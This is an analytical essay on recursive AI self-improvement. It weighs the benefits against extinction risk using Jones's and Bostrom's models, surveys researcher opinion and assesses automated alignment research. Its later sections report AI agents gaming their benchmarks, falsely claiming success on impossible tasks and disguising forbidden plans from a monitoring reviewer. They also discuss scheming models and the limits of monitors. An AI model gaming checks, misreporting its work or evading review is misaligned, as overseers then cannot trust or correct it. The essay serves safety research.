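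Few of these benefits are specific to RSI. If people slowly built a system with the same abilities and checked every change themselves, it could find the same cure for Alzheimer's. RSI would mainly deliver the benefits sooner. The exception would be a cure that only a superintelligence could find, if people could never build a superintelligence without AI doing the research.

Some of the benefits may not need superintelligence. The Stanford economist Jones (2023) points out in *The A.I. Dilemma* that AI already helps with protein folding, drug discovery and reading medical images. A good AI tutor has to be accurate and patient, but it doesn't have to redesign itself. Much of the world's hunger comes from poverty and war rather than ignorance about growing food, so more intelligence might not end it. Clune accepts that society would have to rethink how it distributes resources.

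Getting the same benefits sooner could still save many lives. Bostrom estimates that disease, ageing and other causes kill 170,000 people a day, or about 62 million a year. If RSI ended all these deaths five years sooner, it would save about 310 million people. That is an upper limit, because AI would have to prevent every death and the treatments would have to reach everyone at once.

Medical testing would reduce the gain. Suppose researchers would need ten years to discover a treatment without RSI and one year with it, but trials take eight years either way. Patients would then wait nine years instead of 18, so a tenfold speedup in discovery would only halve the wait. Bostrom himself doubts that AI just short of human level would quickly reduce death rates, because new treatments need long trials and then more time to reach the whole world.

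### Clune's case for going ahead

In a 2026 essay, Clune argues that the potential benefits of self-improving AI outweigh its risks, that humanity will inevitably build it and so needs careful people working on it, and that the technology can help make AI safer. Only the first argument is about whether the world would be better off with RSI than without it.

Clune writes that he has lost sleep over the danger, and he co-authored an article in *Science* that called on humanity to prioritise AI safety. He also writes that the benefits "are more likely to outweigh the risks", but he gives no probability of disaster and does not explain how he compared the two. A good outcome can be likely and still not justify the gamble if the possible loss is far greater than the gain, as it is for someone who plays Russian roulette for a small prize.

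Clune also compares a future with superintelligence to today's suffering. The fairer comparison is with a future in which AI improves more slowly and people get many of the same cures later. He discloses that his company gives him an interest in the answer. That interest is a reason to ask for his numbers, but it doesn't make his argument wrong.

### When a gamble breaks even

Let B be the benefit if all goes well, L the loss if disaster strikes, and *p* the probability of disaster. Going ahead is worthwhile on average if

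(1 − p)B > pL, or p < B/(B + L)

The gamble breaks even at a 10% chance of disaster if the loss is nine times as large as the benefit, and at 0.1% if the loss is 999 times as large.

A gamble can pass this test and still be the wrong choice, because the formula compares going ahead only with doing nothing. Suppose B is 100, L is 900, and RSI carries a 5% risk. Its expected value is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 900, or 50, so it passes. If slower progress would bring a benefit of only 90, because some people would die waiting, but carried a 2% risk, its expected value would be about 70, making it a better choice than RSI.

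Weighing the benefits against the risks would be simple arithmetic if both were on the same scale, but there is no obvious way to measure a cure for cancer and the end of humanity in the same units. Jones and Bostrom have each proposed a way to do so.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In Jones's model, AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate *g* while society uses it, and each year of use has a probability δ of killing everyone. Society decides how many years of use to accept. Another year is worthwhile as long as

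v(c) < g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

Here *c* is consumption, u(c) is the well-being it brings, and u′(c) is the extra well-being from a little more of it. The ratio v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones estimates that v(c) is about 6 for Americans today, because economists value a year of life at around $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year.

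As people get richer, extra money adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying, so v, the value of life relative to consumption, rises. If AI brings 10% growth a year and a 1% annual risk of extinction, society should stop using it when v reaches 10. The level of consumption at which that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ (gamma).

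If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Consumption then has to grow 55-fold for v to rise from 6 to 10, which takes 40 years. By this calculation, it would be worth accepting the total chance of extinction over that period, which is about one in three.

If γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling. With today's consumption set at 1, Jones's figures give

u(c) = 7 − 1/c

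so well-being is 6 now and can never exceed 7. Society should stop after only 4.5 years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%. If γ is 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, with a total risk of 2%.

Jones admits that his 1% annual risk is invented. At 2% a year, g/δ would be 5, which is below 6, so society should not use the AI at all, even if γ is 1. Doubling the invented number changes the answer from 40 years of use to none, so nobody should be confident in either answer.

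The ceiling also limits the benefit of unlimited wealth. If γ is 2, infinite consumption would raise well-being from 6 to 7, while extinction would reduce it from 6 to 0. The break-even risk is therefore 1/(1 + 6), or about 14%. Jones's fuller model gives 7%, because it assumes that ordinary growth of 2% a year would bring people much of the way to the ceiling without AI, which leaves less to gain from taking the risk of RSI.

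The fuller model treats the danger as a single gamble at the start and gives these maximum acceptable risks of extinction:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Halving the death rate raises the average lifespan from 100 years to 200. When γ is 2 or 3, this matters far more than infinite wealth, because the limit on how good each year can be does not limit the value of extra years. Jones finds the enormous risks in the top row unappealing, and economists mostly use values of γ above 1. For those values, the case for accepting a large risk depends almost entirely on medicine, where trials would limit what faster research could achieve.

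Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, a much lower discount rate reduces it from 7.1% to 3.1% if lifespans stay the same, but raises it from 30% to 91% if the death rate halves. Jones explains the increase with a simpler case. If the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long, the population doubles, and someone who adds up everybody's well-being would accept a risk of up to 50% to achieve that. People who don't think a larger population is better in itself have little reason to accept this part of the argument.

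Jones's model leaves out the possibility of making AI safer before using it. Houlden (2024) extended the model in "The AI Dilemma" to include safety progress during a pause. After correcting an error in his code in 2025, he found that pausing was the best choice in some cases. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person faces the same risk either way. He notes that many people would disagree and might therefore accept less risk.

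Jones's figures are also for people with average American consumption. He expects poorer people to be more willing to accept the risk because they gain more from each extra dollar, but that holds only if the growth reaches them.

### The cost of delay

Bostrom measures the benefit in years of life. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. Everyone alive today will die without some medical breakthrough, he argues, so forgoing superintelligence isn't safe either.

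His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that successful superintelligence would give them 1,400 by keeping everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. The benefit is 1,360 years and the loss is 40, so the break-even risk is 1,360/1,400, or 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 33%.

Such a high figure doesn't mean that people should go ahead immediately, because they might be able to reduce the risk by waiting. Bostrom's formula for the best delay is

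t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the risk of disaster now, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, m₀ is the average person's annual risk of death today (1/40), and m₁ is the annual risk after success (1/1,400). Roughly, another year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of disaster by more than the average person's chance of dying that year. If the initial risk is 50%, the formula gives:

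| Yearly reduction in the risk | Best delay | Risk when people go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

(A reduction of 10% means that the risk falls from 50% to 45% in the first year.) The best delay is short when safety work is very slow, because waiting achieves little, and when it is very fast, because the work is soon done. But the risk can still be high after the best delay. In the second row, people would launch superintelligence with almost a one-in-five chance that it would kill everyone.

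The best delay also differs from person to person. In the same row, someone with 75 years left should prefer to wait about 15 years, while someone with four years left should want no delay. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, ill or poor generally have more reason to want superintelligence soon. He acknowledges that grandparents might accept a longer delay for their grandchildren's sake, but adds that younger people may want a shorter one for their parents' sake.

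Much of this depends on how people value very long lives. Few people would toss a coin to decide whether to double their remaining years or die at once. Bostrom allows for this by assuming that extra years gradually lose value, but at the rate he takes from health research, 1,400 years are still worth about 14 times as much as 40. That lowers the break-even risk in the simple calculation only from 97% to about 93%. Someone who saw no value in living more than another 80 years would put the break-even risk at 50%.

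Bostrom doubts that people really feel this way. He thinks they associate great age with illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The patients valued the time they had left, but this is little evidence of whether they would risk it for another thousand years.

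Slower AI progress could still improve medicine, which would weaken Bostrom's argument. He considers a case in which people become confident that a breakthrough other than superintelligence will soon reduce age-related decline by 90%. They could then spend 50 years making superintelligence safer, with a lower risk of dying over that period than they now face over ten years. Anyone who expects ordinary science and today's kind of AI to make great progress against ageing therefore has less to lose from delay.

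Average life expectancy is also a flawed measure when used alone. Bostrom notes that the probability of disaster in his model can also stand for the fraction of humanity that superintelligence is expected to kill. Hardly anyone would accept a superintelligence that was certain to kill 97% of people and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years, even though the average would rise slightly, from the present 40 years to 42.

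### Delay is reversible and extinction is not

A common reply to Bostrom is that people can still build superintelligence after waiting, but cannot reverse extinction. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* discusses the general idea that survival keeps choices open, and objects that people living in a very bad future might be unable to use those choices. Similarly, waiting to build superintelligence keeps that choice open only if people remain able to decide to go ahead, and improves the decision only if they learn something in the meantime.

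Delay is also irreversible for the 62 million people who die each year. Extinction would be worse because it would kill everyone, including the billions who would live through a delay. How much worse depends largely on whether people who have not yet been born count morally.

If future people do count, the loss from extinction could be far larger than anything in Bostrom's calculation. In a 2003 paper, he argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* rejects this argument but describes its reasoning: if humanity spread through space, more than 10²³ people might eventually live, so reducing the chance of extinction by one in a billion would be worth 10¹⁴ lives, over ten thousand times the number alive today.

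This argument's weakness is that it depends entirely on probabilities too small for anyone to estimate. A delay might also increase the chance of extinction, for example by exposing people for longer to engineered diseases. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger from superintelligence against these background dangers. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish people who valued their own survival would accept a higher risk.

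The two points of view can lead to opposite conclusions even without counting 10²³ future lives. Suppose that the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year and that each year of safety work reduces the risk from superintelligence by one percentage point. Waiting a year then removes ten times as much extinction risk as it adds, so it is clearly right if only humanity's survival matters. But the average person alive today has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, which makes waiting wrong if the only goal is to maximize the life expectancy of people alive now.

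In his 2026 paper, Bostrom considers only people alive today, leaves future generations for later work, and warns that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, thinks this disclaimer is too convenient, since Bostrom chose which question to publish on first and policymakers may act on the answer. A reply in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* defends the approach as one of several moral views that would share the decision in a "moral parliament".

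That is a reasonable way to study one part of a difficult question, but Haggstrom is right that acting on that part alone would be reckless. He adds that most people want more than to maximise their own years of life. He expects that they would reject even a 1% risk of everyone dying by 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He cites no survey, so this is a guess, but people who care about their families and countries do have reasons to refuse that a calculation of their own life expectancy leaves out. Haggstrom would want a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone built superintelligence.

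### What AI researchers think

Twenty of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed in August and September 2025 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews, researchers said it would amplify other risks, and one called it "a superset worry" because it would improve all of AI's abilities. Seventeen raised adaptation lag. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, though 16 interviews included doubts about explosive growth.

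Researchers at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvements to existing methods. University researchers held more varied views, and several thought it would require fundamental breakthroughs. A doctoral student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change a whole field, partly because even experts cannot tell in advance which ideas will. One professor, however, saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work. A small group, mostly academics, accepted that recursive self-improvement might be possible but had little concern about the risks.

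Company researchers and academics both face pressures that can bias their views, so neither group is a neutral judge of the other's mistakes. Company researchers have seen the most advanced systems and watched earlier predictions of failure turn out to be wrong. But they work for businesses that benefit from impressive claims, and people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join those businesses. Academics face less commercial pressure, but a doctoral student told the interviewers that other academics may dismiss as a crackpot anyone who raises the idea of an intelligence explosion. A company researcher thought that academics avoid the subject for fear of losing funding.

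The sample cannot show what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and the 157 who did not take part may have been less interested in the subject or less worried about it. Seven of the participants had published relevant work, eight came from conference workshops, and ten came through professional contacts and recommendations. Field and colleagues deliberately looked for people who disagreed with one another, which helps reveal the range of opinion but not how common each opinion is. Only one researcher identified the themes in the transcripts, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have counted them the same way.

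The interviews also covered risks in much more detail than benefits. None of the planned questions asked researchers to compare the two or say whether they would go ahead. A researcher can consider automated AI research the most serious risk from AI and still think the risk is worth taking, as Clune apparently does.

### Opposite conclusions from similar premises

Jacob Coxon, a mathematician who had trained models for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *‘Gambling with our lives’*. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he feared a system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it. He did not think existing models could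 cause human extinction.

Coxon and Clune both expect superintelligence to be extraordinarily powerful, take its dangers seriously, and have worked on building more capable AI. Clune expects the benefits to be larger and believes somebody will build self-improving AI whatever he does. Coxon wants AI companies to coordinate and has suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable, although he doubts the industry is on course to stop racing.

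Clune and Coxon are also answering slightly different questions. Clune is explaining why he should work on self-improving AI. Someone could think the world would be better off without it and still take such a job in the hope of making it safer. Coxon mainly objects to how companies are making a decision that affects everyone. He wrote that the gamble "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", and larger benefits would not answer that objection.

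Jacob Coxon's resignation is better evidence of his sincerity than of misconduct at Anthropic. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had been there for only four months and left before any of his shares vested, so he gave up money by leaving. He also said he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he worried that the pressure to win would eventually lead it to skip steps in overseeing its models.

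Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger but did not resign. International Business Times reports that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, though it was "trying its best".

Even people who accept Hubinger's estimate could disagree about what to do. With γ at 2, a 10% risk is too high in Jones's model if AI only makes people richer, but acceptable if it also doubles their lifespans. The same risk is far below the break-even point in Bostrom's calculation for people alive today, but far above what most people who give great weight to future generations would accept. If two years of safety work could reduce the risk to 5%, all of them might prefer to wait.

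## Whether self-improving AI can do the safety work

Automated alignment research uses AI systems to find ways of aligning later ones. The hope is that two years of safety work might take only a few months if AI did most of it. If this works, the process that makes AI more capable could also make it safer, and companies would have less need to choose between speed and safety.

### The argument that safety can keep pace

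The hopeful argument has four premises:

1. AI that speeds up capability research can also speed up alignment research, because both largely consist of writing code, training models and testing them.
2. If each generation of AI is only a little more capable than the last, the older generation can work out how to align the newer one.
3. People can tell whether this has worked before they rely on the newer generation.
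4. Alignment research speeds up at least as much as capability research does.

If all four are true, safety keeps pace with capability.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) describes how a developer might use AI agents to align their successors. People first confirm that an initial system, Agent 0, is not scheming, which means pursuing a hidden objective. Agent 0 then helps them align Agent 1 and estimate the probability that Agent 1 is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, Agent 1 joins the research and helps assess Agent 2. The process repeats with each new agent, and people do a smaller share of the work each time. The plan requires a trustworthy first agent and small increases in capability from one agent to the next, since Agent 3 may be unable to align something as capable as Agent 30.

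### Weak teachers and strong students

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which copies of Claude ran an alignment research project themselves. The research problem was how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. People would be in the weak teacher's position if they had to supervise AI smarter than they are.

As Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the student had to learn which of two chatbot answers was better from the often mistaken judgements of a model one-eighth its size. The score for each method was the share of the performance gap it recovered:

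share recovered = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the student's accuracy when it learns from correct answers instead of the teacher's answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that is right 70% of the time has recovered half the gap.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, sharing code and findings, and recovered 97%. Their work took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. People had given each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point. Without different starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much as the researchers.

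The comparison somewhat favors the agents. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, they worked a combined 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. They were also tuning known methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. But the agents' research, at $22 an hour, can be useful even if the comparison was unfair.

The agents' methods worked unevenly on other tasks and models. Their best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on programming. The runner-up recovered 75% on mathematics but made the programming results worse. The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems. That method had originally recovered 78% of the gap, but here it raised the score by only half a point, which could easily be chance. They tried only this one method and suspect that they applied it badly. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*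 (2026) acknowledges that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given.

The agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it had the student pick that answer and ignore the teacher. Agents worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they patched the test, the agents found others.

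People chose the problem and how to score it. Anthropic says it deliberately picked a problem unusually well suited to automation, because it has a single objective measure of success. The experiment is therefore good evidence that AI can speed up alignment research where such a measure exists, but it provides little evidence about research without one.

### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) is a larger study of problems closer to the ones people worry about in real models. Agents worked on ten failures, including deception, power seeking, invented facts and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

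Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each copy would propose a training method, write it up before seeing any results, and use it to train a small open model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed on each of several public benchmarks. It took the geometric mean of these figures, which penalises uneven progress. For example, a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third would have an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%. The researchers rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

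Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly persisted in tests with Petri, an auditing tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents' best method closed 85% of the gap, while the human proposals averaged 20%. According to Anthropic, however, Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

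The researchers also had to submit their ideas without testing them, whereas the agents could learn from roughly 150 scored attempts. Picking the highest of 150 scores also exaggerates the winner's quality. If all 150 methods were equally good and the scores had random errors with a standard deviation of two points, the winner would look about five points better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They think the result supports a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine them.

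The study also tested directly whether an older model can align a newer one. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used around 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect alignment score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

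That is impressive for 60 hours' work, though Sonnet 5 spent those hours trying to raise the same score used in the comparison. The early version had also received some training relevant to alignment already. The step between the two models was small, at two points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, an eighth of the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. The hopeful argument relies on many such steps, and one step cannot show whether errors would build up. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

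### Alignment work is harder to score

In both experiments, the agents' goal was to raise a number. Bowkis and colleagues call a task *crisp* if people can verify success and experts agree on the answer, as with a mathematical proof, and *fuzzy* if it has no clear standard. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks easily, such as whether a photograph contains a bus, but they make systematic errors on others.

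Capability research mostly gives clear feedback, since developers can train a model, test it, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers want to know whether a powerful model would do something terrible if it had the chance, but they can't safely test this directly. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much they can infer from the results about the powerful model. That judgement is uncertain even if every experiment gives a clear result.

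Human scientists make bad judgements too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led them to abandon the idea. Scientists usually correct such mistakes because they can keep testing. But a laboratory that wrongly concludes that a dangerous model is safe may release it before anyone finds the mistake.

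Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could happen even if no agent is trying to sabotage the research. Developers train AI to produce work that people approve of, which tends to remove the errors people notice and leave the ones they miss. If reviewers can recognise 80 out of 100 kinds of error, training might eliminate those 80, and the work would look flawless to them while still containing the other 20. AI can also make mistakes that human reviewers wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals to the model under test that it is being checked for scheming.

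Models already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time. The testers could catch this easily because they knew no solution existed, but in alignment research nobody may know whether one exists.

This argument gives a convincing reason to expect hidden errors, but it doesn't show how common they would be. Bowkis and colleagues offer examples but don't use measurements to compare AI-generated alignment research with human research. Human researchers also have a reason to write papers that reviewers will like.

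### Errors that worker and checker share

A developer would probably decide whether a new model is safe by combining many pieces of research, and the combination can be wrong even if each piece is sound. Suppose a safe model always passes a certain kind of test and a scheming one passes half the time. If people start out thinking the model is as likely to be scheming as not, and it passes ten independent tests, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 1 in 1,000.

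Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten tests share a mistaken assumption that would let a scheming model pass every one. The chance that the model is scheming is then about 9%, and a thousand more tests with the same flaw would hardly change it. Bowkis and colleagues expect such shared mistakes to be more common in automated research, because the agents have the same weights, data and training. The volume of research would also make these mistakes harder to find.

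The August study had a version of this problem. Opus 4.8 did the research, checked the code before each experiment and looked for cheating afterwards. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In about two-thirds of these, the agent had simply resubmitted an unchanged method in case it scored higher by chance. In others, it had disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would not recognize it. The 2.4% would miss any cheating that both the worker and the checker failed to recognize. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal it in its written reasoning, but says that this may not be true of future models.

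Human reviewers could catch some of these shared errors, but AI is also taking over the review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people read about 50.

### The last human alignment work

Conitzer calls fully automating alignment research "a contradiction in terms" because building the AI system that takes over the research is itself alignment work, the last that people would do. Once they start the process and step back, they can't correct the system if it is misaligned. He doubts that people can do this last piece of work well when they cannot even agree on what RSI might lead to.

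Supporters can reply that people would only have to align a system about as good at research as they are, which should be easier than aligning a superintelligence directly. This advantage helps only if the system's good behaviour carries over to far more capable successors, and after the handover nobody would be checking whether it did.

Conitzer considers one possible exception. An AI system might simulate people so faithfully that consulting the simulations would, in a sense, keep people involved. This is not possible today, and a less faithful simulation would depend on the system's own model of what people want, which alignment was supposed to get right.

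He thinks that automated alignment would be better than nothing if RSI goes ahead anyway, but that relying on it would be a "Hail Mary". He has the impression that even the people most enthusiastic about it do not feel ready for RSI. Anthropic similarly lists alignment under full RSI among the things it is least certain about. It suggests that models might be wise enough to halt development if they could not solve the problem, but a model would already have to be quite well aligned to do so reliably.

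### Automating only part of the work

Conitzer's objection applies only if people hand all the work to AI. They could instead let AI run the experiments while they choose the problems and judge the results. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that agents still do their best research when they work with people, and that people contribute most by thinking of ideas. It also reports that current agents are not good enough at locating cheating in a piece of work.

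Chen and colleagues seem to have found the opposite about ideas. The 30 runs they started from a human idea did about as well as the 30 that chose their own direction. The tasks may explain the difference. The agents in the August study tried to do well on benchmarks that people had already chosen, while *Aligning Autoresearch* studied how to create benchmarks. If that is the explanation, people are most useful for deciding what to measure. Wen and colleagues likewise expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations.

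AI could also concentrate on safety tasks with checkable answers. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated loop that attacks a model, tries out ways of training it to resist, and then attacks the updated model. The loop accepts an update only if the model becomes safer, still follows instructions well and does not refuse too many harmless requests. Across four models, repeated updates cut the success rate of a type of attack not used in training from 86% to 31%. The search procedure and the tests stayed fixed, so the system could not lower the standards it had to meet.

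Benchmarks don't test for failures that nobody has thought of. Clune argues that open-ended search can find these, and he and his colleagues have worked on methods, including Rainbow Teaming and Automated Capability Discovery, that automatically look for surprising abilities and weaknesses in leading models so that developers can fix them. The tendency of open-ended search to produce surprises is dangerous elsewhere, but it is useful in testing because problems can be found before release. The search can still miss a failure if the model behaves well whenever it detects a test, or if the judge doesn't recognise the failure as one. Chen and colleagues suggest training another model on the history of earlier failures to predict which new ones will appear in the next generation.

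Progress on checkable problems might eventually help with the others. Wen and colleagues hope that a general way for weak models to supervise strong ones would let people train AI to judge fuzzy research too. Bowkis and colleagues discuss two routes. Developers could train AI on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over to harder ones, but they would need some way of judging the harder tasks to confirm that it had. Or they could break a hard judgement into easier parts, for example by having two AI systems debate it and asking a person to settle the decisive point. Somebody would still have to combine the answers, which may share the same errors. Bowkis and colleagues propose trying such methods on research problems that people have already solved but the models have not seen.

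### When safety would gain more than capability

Whether safety gains more depends partly on how much of each kind of research people still have to do. If people do a share *h* of the work at their usual speed and AI does the rest *s* times faster, the research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (h + (1 − h)/s)

Suppose AI works 20 times faster than people, and people still have to do 5% of capability research but 20% of safety research, because safety needs more judgement. Capability research then goes about ten times faster and safety research only about four times faster. To keep the old balance between the two, a company would need roughly two and a half times as many people and agents working on safety, assuming progress grows in proportion to their number.

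These shares are invented, and there is good reason to think safety could do better. Wen and colleagues say alignment research has far more promising directions than researchers to pursue them, and their agents' experiments needed little computing power. A shortage of chips is more likely to hold back capability research on the largest models. Cheap research labour would therefore help safety research more than capability research, provided useful safety experiments stay small.

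Chen and colleagues warn that some failures might appear only when agents work for days at a time, and that researchers might need many long runs to see them reliably. In the August study, five agents tested about 150 methods in 48 hours, or about 30 each. If each test had taken three days, the same work would have taken three months. Safety research will gain more only if short experiments predict the results of long ones, and if high scores mean that a model will behave well when it matters.

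Checking would also have to speed up while staying independent, or human review would become the bottleneck here too. Some safety discoveries would speed up capability research. For example, a good way for weaker supervisors to train stronger models could help a company build more capable models for tasks with few known correct answers.

Speeding up safety research as much as capabilities research might not be enough. Bowkis and colleagues point out that more capable systems have more ways to misbehave and can produce work that is harder to evaluate, so each generation may need more safety research than the last. If the amount needed doubled each generation while the time between generations stayed the same, the pace of safety research would also have to double each generation.

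Nobody has published good evidence on whether AI raises the productivity of safety teams as much as that of other research teams. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues also say this is unclear, and recommend that companies test AI on both kinds of research and survey their staff to find out. They note that randomised trials would also help but take much more effort. Anthropic already polls its research staff about how much AI helps them, so it could start by publishing the safety teams' answers separately.

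## The argument that someone else will do it anyway

Many people who fear recursive self-improvement (RSI) work on it anyway because they think somebody else would carry on if they stopped. They claim both that RSI is inevitable and that a careful developer does better by taking part than by abstaining. Clune believes humanity is bound to make self-improving AI and concludes that the best thing he can do is work hard to make it safe, but this conclusion does not follow from inevitability alone.

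### What taking part has to change

Even if others will go ahead anyway, a careful developer has to show that disaster is less likely if it takes part. A looter may be right that a shop will be empty by morning whether or not he joins in, but to claim that he is helping the shopkeeper, he would have to show that the shop ends up better off because he was there.

Suppose a careless developer's project has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, a careful developer's has a 10% chance, and only the first project to finish matters. If the careful developer joins and has an even chance of finishing first, the risk falls from 20% to 15%. But if competition makes both developers hurry, adding six percentage points to each project's risk, the overall risk rises to 21%. The careful developer should therefore join in the first case but not the second, even though RSI is equally inevitable in both.

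The claim of inevitability is also doubtful. Anthropic writes that RSI "is not inevitable". Karpf argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that new technologies develop in the directions that make money, and that regulation changes which uses make money. This is a good reason to think that governments could delay or redirect RSI, though one country's rules might not stop another country from building it. Even if somebody is certain to build it eventually, it still matters when and how carefully they do.

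A developer who says "they will do it anyway" needs a narrower claim, that its rivals would do the same thing about as soon and as dangerously without it. This is least plausible for the company in the lead. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted by Willison (2026), proposed that the laboratory with the best model could slow RSI by letting everyone else use the model but not using it for its own frontier research. He wrote that the frontier would then stay where it was "by definition". That is too strong, because a follower could use the model to overtake the leader. But a company cannot easily excuse its work by pointing to rivals who are not yet able to do it. (Howard himself does not want to slow RSI down.)

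### When the risks of two projects add up

Conitzer tests the argument with a game in which two players, which could be companies or countries, each decide whether to start RSI. A player who starts gets a benefit of 1, and each project does expected damage of *r* to both players. Conitzer considers only what each player gains or loses, not what would be best for the world.

| Outcome for one player | Formula | r = 1/4 | r = 3/4 | r = 3/2 |
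|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both start | 1 − 2r | 1/2 | −1/2 | −2 |
| Only this player starts | 1 − r | 3/4 | 1/4 | −1/2 |
| Only the other player starts | −r | −1/4 | −3/4 | −3/2 |
| Neither starts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The damage *r* is the expected harm relative to the benefit, not a probability. If RSI had a 10% chance of causing a disaster 15 times as bad as the benefit is good, *r* would be 3/2.

Starting raises a player's payoff by 1 − *r* whether the other player starts (from −*r* to 1 − 2*r*) or abstains (from 0 to 1 − *r*). A player should therefore start whenever *r* is below 1 and abstain whenever it is above 1. Only when *r* is below 1/2, however, is the payoff each player gets if both start, 1 − 2*r*, higher than the 0 each gets if both abstain.

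When *r* is 1/4, neither player needs the excuse that the other will pursue RSI anyway, because both gain from it despite the risk. An agreement to abstain would lower each player's payoff by 1/2.

When *r* is 3/4, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by starting, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither started. The other player probably will start anyway, but using that as an excuse to join in ignores the extra damage. A player who joins in gains only 1/4 overall and lowers the other player's payoff by 3/4. An agreement to abstain would leave each player 1/2 better off than if both started. Either could still gain 1/4 by secretly breaking it, so they would need a way to detect violations and an expected penalty of more than 1/4.

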